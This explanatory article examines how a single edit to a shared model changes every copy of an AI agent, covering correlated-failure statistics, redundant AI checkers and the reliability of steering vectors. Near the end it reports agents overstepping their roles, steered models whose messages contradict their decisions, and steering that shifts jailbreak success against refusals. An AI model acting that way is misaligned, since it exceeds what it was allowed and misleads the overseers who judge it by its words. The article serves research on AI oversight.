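# Changing every copy of an AI agent at once: uniform control, correlated failure and deliberate diversity

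## What does it mean to edit every copy of an agent at once?

An AI agent is a program that observes some environment, such as a website or a company's files, and acts on it, usually to reach a goal that a person has set. Most current agents combine a large language model with tools, communication protocols and some form of memory, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls software scaffolding. Agents that different companies sell under different names often run on the same few models. Whoever controls such a model, or the instructions that go with it, can therefore change how a very large number of agents behave in a single step, which can fix a fault in all of them or introduce one.

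### One set of weights, many conversations

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with text. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A company that offers a model to the public loads the same file of weights onto many servers. When a user sends a message, a server runs the whole conversation so far through the weights and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Only the input text differs between conversations, so one server can work on many at once without mixing them up.

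A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with its own conversation, tools and task. The *population* is all the copies together, whether or not they interact. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, describes one way they can interact, in which an orchestrator copy sends instructions to other copies, its subagents. Many copies exist only briefly. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay responding to that document, describes instances that handle a single subtask with no information about how it fits into the larger job.

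Copies of one model share a set of token probabilities, but they do not produce identical replies, because the choice of each token involves chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial models' replies vary from run to run even at "temperature 0", a setting at which the system should always take the most probable token.

An *edit* is one change to a prompt, setting, activation or weight, applied to many copies of an agent. It changes how likely all of them are to take certain actions. Suppose an edit raises the chance that an agent deletes a file without asking from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Hardly any individual user would notice, but across a million tasks in which an agent could do this, the expected number of such deletions rises from 1,000 to 3,000.

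All copies of an agent use the same centrally stored weights and standing instructions, so replacing these changes how the agent handles every user's next request. The main exception is a model whose weights outsiders have downloaded. Its developer can publish a new version but cannot change the copies on other people's machines.

### The levers

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. (An operator is a business that builds its product on somebody else's model.) Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline whose prompt says "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to", plausibly so that customers do not mistake a chatbot's remark for a forecast of delays. The model processes this line before the customer's first message, and the line affects the probabilities of everything that follows. Because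 the server works from the full text at every turn, a new prompt can take effect mid-conversation. It affects only the product that uses it, so the airline's instruction would not change a coding agent that runs on the same model.

Product settings change how the model runs without changing its instructions or weights. One important setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. If a company lowers the default, every copy using that default tends to answer faster and at lower cost, but also to get more hard problems wrong. A user who gets one poor answer can't easily tell whether the new setting or bad luck caused it.

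A *steering vector* acts inside the model. As text passes through, each layer of the network represents it as a list of numbers, the activations. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that goes with a trait, for instance by running the model on polite and on rude text and taking the average difference. They then add that direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction, α sets the strength of the push, and h' is what the next layer receives. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, but this example uses three. If h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 2, then h' = h + αv = (1.7, −1.0, 3.6). Multiplying the activations by v entry by entry and adding the results gives the amount of the trait, which rises from 1.9 in h to 3.9 in h'. With α = −2 it would fall to −0.1. The addition is the same in every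 copy, although the copies start from different values of h. Askell and colleagues mention this kind of direct intervention only in passing, among the practices whose consequences for Claude's welfare Anthropic intends to consider.

A *fine-tune* is further training that changes the weights themselves:

W' = W + ΔW

W stands for the old weights, ΔW for the change that training produced and W' for the new weights. This looks like the steering formula, but here the amount added depends on the input. A layer multiplies its weights by its input x, so the fine-tune adds ΔW·x to the output. Suppose part of the network has two inputs and one output, and ΔW = (0, 0.5). The fine-tune then adds nothing to the output for the input (1, 0), but adds 2 for (0, 4). A tester who tried only inputs like the first would conclude that the fine-tune had done nothing. A fine-tune can also change more than expected,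 because training on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, as Askell and colleagues report.

The table compares the levers. Its entries for speed are rough orders of magnitude.

| Lever | Speed | Reach | Reversal | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | One product, or one operator’s agents | Restore the old text | Plain text, if the company publishes it |
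| Product setting | Minutes | Every copy on the default | Reset the value | Only the speed, length and quality of replies |
| Steering vector | Minutes, once researchers have the vector | Every copy on servers that add it | Set α to 0 | Only behaviour; text and weights stay the same |
| Fine-tune | Days or weeks of training, then a quick swap | Every product that uses the new weights | Reload the old weights | Behaviour; for downloadable models also the numbers, which are hard to interpret |

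Reversal is less complete than it looks in the table. Developers can go back to an old fine-tune only if somebody kept the old weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it deploys, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. No lever can recall an email that an agent has already sent. Text that a copy wrote under the faulty edit also stays in its conversation and keeps influencing later replies.

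Outsiders occasionally discover what training has put into a model's weights. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that this text was not in the system prompt; Anthropic had trained the model on it. Askell confirmed the find, and in January 2026 the company published the full document of more than 35,000 tokens. Weiss was fortunate that there was a text to recover, because fine-tuning on thousands of scored examples leaves nothing as readable.

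### Three sources of sameness

When many agents do the same thing, the cause may be a shared model, a shared edit or a shared input. *The Same Dice*, a pre-registered experiment published in November 2026 by the small independent website Artificial Wasteland, shows the effects of a shared model and a shared input separately. The experimenters asked forty fresh copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all forty returned 37. They then asked for a number that few of the other copies would choose. Most copies looked for a source of randomness, found a session identifier (a string that labels the session) in their surroundings and calculated a number from it. Eighteen of the forty arrived at 60 because they all had the same identifier.

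Warning the copies that they all had the same identifier helped little, because they avoided the obvious number but converged again on 58 and 86. A private token, a shuffled list or a single shell command spread their choices about as well as rolling dice would. Private randomness helps copies differ when any answer will do, but it cannot help when only one answer is right and the model they share tends to get it wrong.

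A shared input can also make different models fail together. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) sent corrupted material to eight deployed AI routes and counted how often each failed to repair it exactly. When each route received an independently drawn corrupted version, all eight failed on 4.59% of items. When they all received the same version, all eight failed on 6.98%. The average failure rate barely changed, from 59.23% to 59.91%. The study did not meet its own confirmation rule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It still suggests that an average score can stay flat while the number of items that every model fails goes up.

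A shared edit is added after the original training and is separate from the task. It need not be large or technical. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that a severe conflict of meaning in the instructions multiplied joint failure by about 4.3. They built that conflict as a stress test and make no claim about how often it arises in practice. Models can also fail together because a task is hard, so joint failure should be treated with caution as evidence of a shared edit. In the same study, most of the agreement among models in older test results disappeared after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions.

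Identifying which source is responsible matters because the remedies differ. Rolling back an edit won't help if the problem is a bad document that every agent has read. A flaw in the weights will remain even after the document is cleaned up, and fixing it takes retraining or another model.

### A new edit and a standing monoculture

*Monoculture* means that many users or organisations rely on the same model or on very similar ones, even if the products have different names. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Reid and colleagues use “monoculture collapse” to describe agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs, and they consider it a danger even within a single organisation that configures all its own agents.

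Monoculture of this kind is an ongoing condition. Its flaws emerge as circumstances expose them, so the people who depend on the model have time to learn which tasks to keep away from it. An edit changes every copy at a particular moment. After that, the population's existing track record, perhaps months long, comes from a version that no longer runs, and workarounds that users built for the old behaviour may immediately stop working.

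Testing before release can catch some faults, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose an edit causes a serious fault in 1 of every 50,000 conversations, and the company tries it on 10,000 representative conversations before release. The chance that the tests show no fault is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. If the product handles ten million conversations a day, the company should then expect about 200 faults on the first day. If the edit had spread gradually to new users, the early cases would have served as a warning to the rest. Real tests are often less representative, because testers choose the situations and the public brings others. Faults can also be correlated, so that many occur together and a bad day is much worse than the average suggests.

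### A reply as a policy

Askell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a single reply by imagining that 1,000 different users send Claude the question “What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?” A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to keep their homes safe, and the information is easy to find. Askell and colleagues therefore conclude that Claude can reasonably explain which chemicals to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant if the request is for detailed step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Because Claude cannot tell which of the 1,000 users it is answering, and will tend to treat them all the same way, its decisions about how to respond are “more like policies than individual choices”.

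A small calculation makes the exercise concrete. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, c the harm from each misuse and b the benefit to each of the others. Answering all N senders does more good than harm when

N[(1 − p)b − pc] > 0

If p is 1 in 1,000, this holds as long as one misuse does less than 999 times as much harm as one honest use does good. If p is one in a million, the limit is 999,999, and some requests exceed even that. So Askell and colleagues want Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others, and to help with some low-risk tasks even if most senders have bad intentions. N determines how much damage a wrong choice causes, but it doesn't affect which choice is right.

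They draw a related lesson for agents that might act on their own initiative, using the example of an agent that finds evidence, in the middle of a task, that its operator is running a massive fraud. One of their reasons for caution is that errors can “compound or be duplicated across conversations” and may then be harder to correct. A human accountant who misreads a ledger raises one false alarm, but if a model tends to misread such ledgers, its copies will raise false alarms wherever similar ledgers turn up.

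An edit goes further than any of these cases because it changes the policy for every message at once, including messages that nobody imagined a thousand people sending. But the ability to make such edits is also a safeguard. Askell and colleagues place great weight on people being able to find and correct a model’s harmful values or mistaken views “before they proliferate”, and a correction that reached only some copies would leave those flaws in the rest.

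Suppose a hundred firms run agents on a model that one developer maintains. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in the model, the developer may be able to remove it for all of them that afternoon. If each firm had its own team to make the repair, the teams would finish at different times, and a few would never do it. But a bad edit by the single developer affects all hundred firms, while a bad edit by one of the separate teams affects only one. Whether it is safer to have one developer edit every copy depends on how often edits go wrong compared with how often flaws need urgent repair, how quickly anyone notices a problem, and whether people can undo the harm done in the meantime.

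## What does correlation change about the risk?

Over ten years, a hundred firms that share one developer may suffer the same number of bad edits per firm as a hundred firms that each maintain their own agents. But each of the shared developer's mistakes reaches all hundred firms on the same day, while the separate teams make theirs on different days. Pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly failures tend to coincide. It doesn't change the average number of failures, but it can greatly widen the range of outcomes. Whether a wider range is bad depends on the kind of harm.

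### The average and the spread

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent. Each copy does one task a day and has a 1% chance of failing at it. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let S be the day's total:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, so the expected number of failures is Np = 10. Expected values add even when failures are correlated, so this holds whether the copies fail independently, always fail together, or fall somewhere in between. An edit that raised ρ but left p unchanged would not change the company's long-run failure rate.

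It would show up in the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. For one copy, Xᵢ is always 0 or 1, so its square equals itself and its variance is p − p² = p(1−p) = 0.0099. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of copies. The covariance is positive when two copies tend to fail on the same days. Dividing it by p(1−p) gives the correlation ρ, so each pair contributes ρp(1−p). There are N(N−1) ordered pairs, and therefore

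Var(S) = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) goes through the same steps for AI agents that compete for a limited resource. The bracket is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance that independent copies would have. It grows quickly with the number of copies because 1,000 copies form 999,000 ordered pairs. A correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to notice between any two copies, almost doubles the variance of the total.

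The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is roughly how far a typical day is from the average.

| ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

If the copies fail independently, the company sees between 4 and 16 failures on most days and can staff its support desk accordingly. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 copies fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99.

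Correlation can also be negative, but only slightly in a large population. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro show in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) that when Np is a whole number, the lowest possible value is −1/(N−1), or about −0.001 here. At that value exactly ten copies would fail every day, though which ten would vary.

### The effective number and the floor

Companies often track the share of tasks that fail, S/N, and expect it to become steadier as they add copies. Dividing the total by N divides its variance by N², which gives p(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]/N. The share among n independent copies has variance p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

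n = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) takes this formula from survey statistics, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than their number suggests. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and a million copies to slightly less than ten.

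The limit is easier to see if σ² stands for the variance of one copy and the formula is split in two:

Var(S/N) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding copies shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit a risk floor and found that for AI traders it was about half of a single model's variance. In the 1,000-copy example, the floor at ρ = 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00099, or a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. A failure rate that averages 1% would therefore typically vary by about three points even with a million copies, compared with about a hundredth of a point if the copies were independent.

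All this assumes that ρ stays the same as the population grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the assumption on teams of up to thirty agents, mostly small open-weight models. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the answers kept getting more varied as teams grew, as long as the agents did not see each other's work. But when answers were scored only as right or wrong, the effective number levelled off under every condition. The extra agents gave different wrong answers but added few independent chances of being right.

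Varying the prompts won't necessarily raise the limit on how many independent readings the copies count as. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) considers agents that each extract an estimate from the same evidence. If errors in the evidence and errors in reading it contribute equally to the variance, and the reading errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the overall correlation is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Any number of copies is then equivalent to at most 1.33 independent readings. Making the reading errors independent would raise the limit to 2. To exceed 2, the company would need other evidence. Limits this low may be realistic for some uses. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts the effective number of AI wealth advisers at about two, however many clients they serve.

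### When one failure is enough

Suppose each copy can read the private key that the company uses to sign its software, and a copy fails by posting that key publicly. One leak is a disaster because anyone who finds the key can forge an update, and further leaks of the same key add almost no harm.

If the copies are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the key on a given day is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The chance of at least one leak is

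1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

If the copies are perfectly correlated, either they all leak the key or none does, and the chance of a leak on a given day is 1%. The company would much prefer this to independent copies, even though the expected number of leaks is ten a day in both cases.

Even with this advantage, a correlated population with a 1% daily chance of a leak has a 97% chance of a leak within a year, so the company still needs to lower p or take the key away from the agents. Perfect correlation is also hard to achieve. Copies of one model choose their words partly at random, so a rare slip will usually occur in some conversations and not others.

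### When every copy must fail

Redundant checkers are the opposite case. A company might ask two copies of a model to review each piece of code and release it only if neither objects, so that a bug gets through only if both miss it. Suppose each checker misses 10% of bugs. The covariance of two checkers is the probability that both fail minus p², and it also equals ρp(1−p). Rearranging gives the formula that Fontana and colleagues use for two borrowers who both default:

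P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of bugs and their misses are independent, 0.1² = 1% of bugs get past both. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the share is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. Adding the second checker then cuts the share of missed bugs from 10% to 6.4%, when the company may have been counting on 1%. The second checker misses only 10% of bugs overall, but 64% of the bugs that got past the first. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the correlation.

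A third checker may catch very few additional bugs. One way to get p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6 is for every copy of the model to miss the same 6.25% of bugs, while each copy independently misses 4% of the rest. Three checkers then miss 6.256% of bugs and a hundred miss 6.25%, whereas three independent checkers would miss 0.1%. Reliability engineers describe this dependence with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. Here it is 6.25/10, or 62.5%. To compare repair policies, Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, calibrated 31 failure models to the same beta factor for pairs of components, since systems with the same pairwise figure can still differ in how often larger groups fail.

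Correlation also weakens majority voting. If the company rejects code when most checkers object, and the checkers are usually right and err independently, the majority is almost always right once there are enough of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why this fails when correlation persists as agents are added. The variance of the share of correct agents approaches p(1−p)ρ instead of zero, where p is each agent's chance of being correct and ρ is the correlation between agents.

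A further problem, described in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026), is that a majority rule makes a small bias more decisive. Averaging more independent inputs, by contrast, improves precision and leaves the expected result unchanged. If each copy has a 60% chance of missing a confusing bug, a single checker still catches it 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 1,001 copies will almost certainly let it through.

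### Losses that grow faster than failures

Most harms lie between these extremes. Suppose one engineer repairs failed agents at a rate of one an hour, and each customer waits until their agent is fixed. With S failures, the customers wait a total of 1 + 2 + … + S = S(S+1)/2 hours. The expected total wait therefore depends on the average of S², which is the variance plus the square of the mean. It is about 60 hours for independent copies, 554 hours at ρ = 0.1 and 5,005 hours at ρ = 1, even though the engineer averages ten hours of repairs a day in all three cases.

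When software is identical, correlation raises the expected loss as well as making it less predictable. In insurance and investment, diversification usually leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* finds that identical software gives a firm a higher expected loss than diverse software, so even a firm indifferent to risk has a reason to diversify. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines a related conflict between individual and collective safety in banking. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in the same way, several may fail together.

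The reverse holds when each further failure adds less harm than the one before. If a hundred copies fail because of one faulty setting, engineers can diagnose it once and repair them all, whereas a hundred unrelated failures might need a hundred diagnoses. The leaked key is an extreme example, since the first failure does all the harm.

### Limited capacity to respond

Suppose the company has enough staff to deal with 50 failures a day, and customers are harmed only when there are more. A thousand independent copies would practically never exceed this limit. Perfectly correlated copies would exceed it on 1% of days, leaving 950 failures unattended each time.

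The choice is less obvious for a company that can handle only ten failures a day, because correlation makes overload rarer but much more severe. Independent copies exceed the limit on about 42% of days, usually by a little, while perfectly correlated copies still exceed it on 1%. But the average number of unattended failures per day is about 1.2 for independent copies and 9.9 for correlated ones.

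This qualifies Mori and Johnson's argument that when expected demand equals capacity, the extra variance from correlation makes overload more likely. That is true in the small groups they studied. If four agents each request a unit of some resource half the time and only two units are available, independent agents overload the system 31% of the time and identical ones 50%. With 1,000 copies and a 1% failure rate, correlation makes overload less frequent.

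When ρ is between 0 and 1, p, N and ρ together do not determine the chance of overload. For example, two populations of 1,000 copies can both have p = 1%, ρ ≈ 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32 failures, but fail in different patterns. In one, a shared fault disables every copy on about one day in a thousand, and on other days each copy fails independently with a probability of 0.9%. In the other, on about 9.2% of days each copy has a 10.9% chance of failing, and on the remaining days none fail.

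| Chance on any given day | Rare total failure | Frequent bad days |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 99.99% | 9.2% |
| More than 50 failures | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| More than 200 failures | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| All 1,000 copies fail | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A company that can handle 50 failures should worry more about the frequent bad days, while one that can handle 200 is in danger only from the rare total failure. If a single failure would be disastrous, the population with frequent bad days is far safer. The effective number is about ten for both populations and can't be used to distinguish them, because it matches only the variance.

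The two patterns can share a correlation because ρ summarises a whole distribution of shared conditions. Let Q be the failure probability that all copies have on a particular day, given whatever edit, document or type of task they have in common. If they otherwise fail independently, the chance that two given copies both fail is the average of Q², and so

ρ = Var(Q) / [p(1−p)]

Many distributions of Q have the same variance. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses this type of model for loans and finds that p and ρ matter most for the number of defaults, except at the extreme percentiles. Those percentiles, which matter most in planning for a disaster, depend on how often the shared conditions become very bad.

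### Why ρ is hard to estimate in advance

For the population with the rare total failure, even a careful one-year record can't give an estimate close to the truth. There is about a 69% chance that the shared fault doesn't occur during the year. The company would then see around nine failures a day, scattered as independent failures would be, and would estimate ρ at about zero and the effective number at about 1,000, when the true figures are 0.1 and ten. If the fault occurs once that year, the estimate of ρ jumps to about 0.23.

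Running more copies does not help, because a million copies run under the same 365 days of shared conditions as a thousand. The company needs more days, or more edits, on which something shared could have gone wrong. Test results have a similar weakness. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), ρ is an average of pairwise correlations across tasks and agents. This average is a sensible way to predict how a team will do on similar tasks, but it contains no information about a shared fault if the tasks never include the conditions that trigger that fault.

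Lenders have struggled for decades to estimate correlation, because borrowers seldom default together and the data are scarce. Pinera-Esquivel (2024), in *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan*, simulated four loan portfolios with thousands of borrowers over 20 periods, so that the true correlation was known. This was the correlation between borrowers' underlying creditworthiness, not between the defaults themselves. Standard 95% intervals missed the true value in both portfolios where it was low. A Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about plausible values and updates it with the data, captured the true value in all four. When there have been no defaults, lenders may have to take a correlation from another source. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* uses 12%, the minimum in the Basel II banking rules for corporate loans.

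Nuclear engineers face the same shortage of data on software faults that disable several safety systems at once. The method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) sets the beta factor by grading a system in eight categories, adding up the points and dividing by 51,000. The result ranges from 0.001 for the best grades to 0.3 for the worst. The method still relies on judgement, but it makes that judgement systematic and open to inspection.

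*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) shows how much such judgements can matter. In its example, engineers recorded 36 failures in a system with four redundant components. A single component failed in 35 of them, and two failed together in the other. From this record, the estimated share of future failures in which all four components fail together ranges from 0.1% to 2.5%, depending on the engineers' starting assumption. Troffaes and colleagues therefore calculate with a set of starting assumptions and report the lowest and highest results. A company with 1,000 copies could do the same with ρ. If it considers values from 0.01 to 0.2 plausible, the standard deviation of its daily failures lies between 10 and 45, and it can check whether its staff would cope at the upper end.

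## Does one edit have the same effect in every copy?

The calculations so far gave every copy the same chance of failing on a given day. In practice that chance varies, because each copy works on its own text and the effect of an edit depends on that text. The same steering vector, fine-tune or line in a system prompt can help in most conversations, do nothing in others and backfire in a few. Researchers have measured this mostly on models small enough for a university laboratory, so the exact rates may not hold for the largest commercial models.

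### How to compute a steering vector

Most steering studies use a method called contrastive activation addition, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe step by step. Researchers write a question with two possible answers, one that shows the target trait and one that doesn't. They run the model on the question with the first answer attached and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer. Then they do the same with the second answer and subtract. Averaging the differences over N questions gives the vector:

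v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the trait, yᵢ⁻ is the answer that doesn't, and a stands for the recorded activations. Averaging should cancel what is specific to individual questions and keep what they share. The result is v in the steering formula, h' = h + αv.

The average difference can point the wrong way for some questions, and the average alone doesn't show when this happens. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the differences for three questions are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their average is v = (1, 0). Adding v moves the activations towards the answer with the trait on the first two questions, but towards the other answer on the third, because the difference for that question points in the opposite direction to v.

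### Inputs on which steering works backwards

Tan and colleagues looked for such cases in 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait or attitude, with two chat models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and for each question fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer with the trait. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Slopes varied widely within every trait, and in several sets almost half the questions had negative slopes.

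Part of this variation came from the layout of the questions. For some traits, steering worked much better when the answer with the trait was option A, and for others when it was option B. Shuffling the options to balance the examples before computing the vectors did not remove this problem.

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another, as a company would if it applied the same vector to copies with different system prompts. Most vectors still worked, though usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because developers usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

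A year later, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 sets of questions on one of the same models. They built the vectors from seven styles of prompt, and for every style the average effect was in the intended direction. But steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Steering was more reliable for traits where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which a developer can check before using a vector.

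An edit can also fail because of the particular prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by their geometry. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the group tested, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The study interprets this as a sign that the model does not represent the concept at all for that prompt.

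The average effect of an edit can be stable even when the effect varies from question to question. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose layers and strengths for four models and seven traits on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. Steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. A company couldn't tell from these averages alone whether the edit works in every copy, because the average gain would also be 12.5 points if two thirds of the questions gained 25 points and the other third lost 12.5.

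Multiple-choice results may not carry over to free writing either. Raj gave the steered models 24 open prompts for each of three traits, and another model graded the replies from 0 to 4. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, changed as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination, or making things up, averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction, so steering meant to reduce it slightly increased it on these prompts.

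### Steering an agent's decisions

An agent's choices matter more than its answers to a questionnaire. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on 50 moral dilemmas when instructions encouraged altruism and when they discouraged it. The model then played six games from experimental economics while steered with this vector at strengths from −5 to 5.

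In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at strength 3. In its explanations, it used the word "kind" about once per reply at strength 3 and wrote about "utility" instead at strength −3.

Steering away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects. The model became slightly more selfish down to strength −2. It offered more money again beyond that, both in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction in the model. Reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the push in the formula, but doesn't necessarily reverse the behaviour.

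Very strong steering in either direction degraded the model's output. The stated reasons did not match the choices, the text occasionally switched between English and Chinese, and the output varied less from one run to the next. If variation also falls in agents at work, an edit that is too strong would make the copies perform worse and make them more likely to make the same mistake.

Steering also affected what the model wrote differently from what it did. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. When steering strength rose from 0 to 5, a grading model's score for altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only half. With a vector for forgiveness, the model's writing and decisions sometimes moved in opposite directions. In games about restoring trust after a betrayal, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence but sent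 only about $30, less than it had sent before steering. A company that judged this edit by its agents' messages would have thought them more forgiving when their decisions had become less so. These results come from single-round games with one small model, whereas real agents deal with the same people repeatedly.

### Side effects on other behaviour

A steering vector also changes behaviours other than the one it targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score each reply on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which a single user would hardly notice.

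Much of this followed a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. A vector for taking more initiative also tended to make explanations longer and replies less concise. Some effects did not hold in reverse. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A common way to predict side effects is to measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. That measure can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a push would travel through the later layers. Without doing any steering, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases their method had flagged as important.

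*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering consistently shifted the success rate of attempts to get round a model's refusals, partly because the vectors overlapped with the model's internal direction for refusing. An edit intended to change only the style of replies can therefore weaken safety training. Ong and colleagues found that a small overlap did not predict the measured effect on refusals, so it does not prove that an edit is safe.

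Steering can also reduce a model's capabilities. Raj limited the strength of steering to keep scores on three standard tests from falling by more than three percentage points. Of 55 combinations of model, trait and direction, 40 then met both the behavioural and the capability criteria on new questions. But accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell by about ten points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the decline was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Still, Raj's result shows how an edit can pass the tests chosen for it and lower performance on others.

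Side effects are also uneven across users. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour. On both models they tested, any form of activation steering that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had more side effects. When they moved from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but replies became less relevant and less fluent. If a company tested a steering vector only in English, its Korean customers could get a similar benefit but worse replies, and an average across all users might barely show the difference.

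### Steering only when a test calls for it

One response is conditional steering, which leaves most conversations unchanged by adding the vector only when a test on the model's activations suggests it is needed. Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a version for refusals, because a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones. They compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts and used the difference to decide when to apply the vector.

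Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, adjust the strength continuously instead:

h' = h + αpv

Here p is a detector's estimate of the probability that the agent is going wrong at that moment. If α = 2, the push has a strength of 0.1 when p = 0.05 and 1.8 when p = 0.9. The detector computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. The researchers train it on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour.

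Researchers applied the method to systems in which several copies of a model play different roles in a software company. The copies often overstep their roles, for example when an agent that should only review code rewrites it. The share of tasks with at least one such incident fell from 42.67% to 7.75% in one system and from 25.33% to 7.83% in another. Fine-tuning the model to stay in its role instead reduced the rates to 11.50% and 19.33%, respectively.

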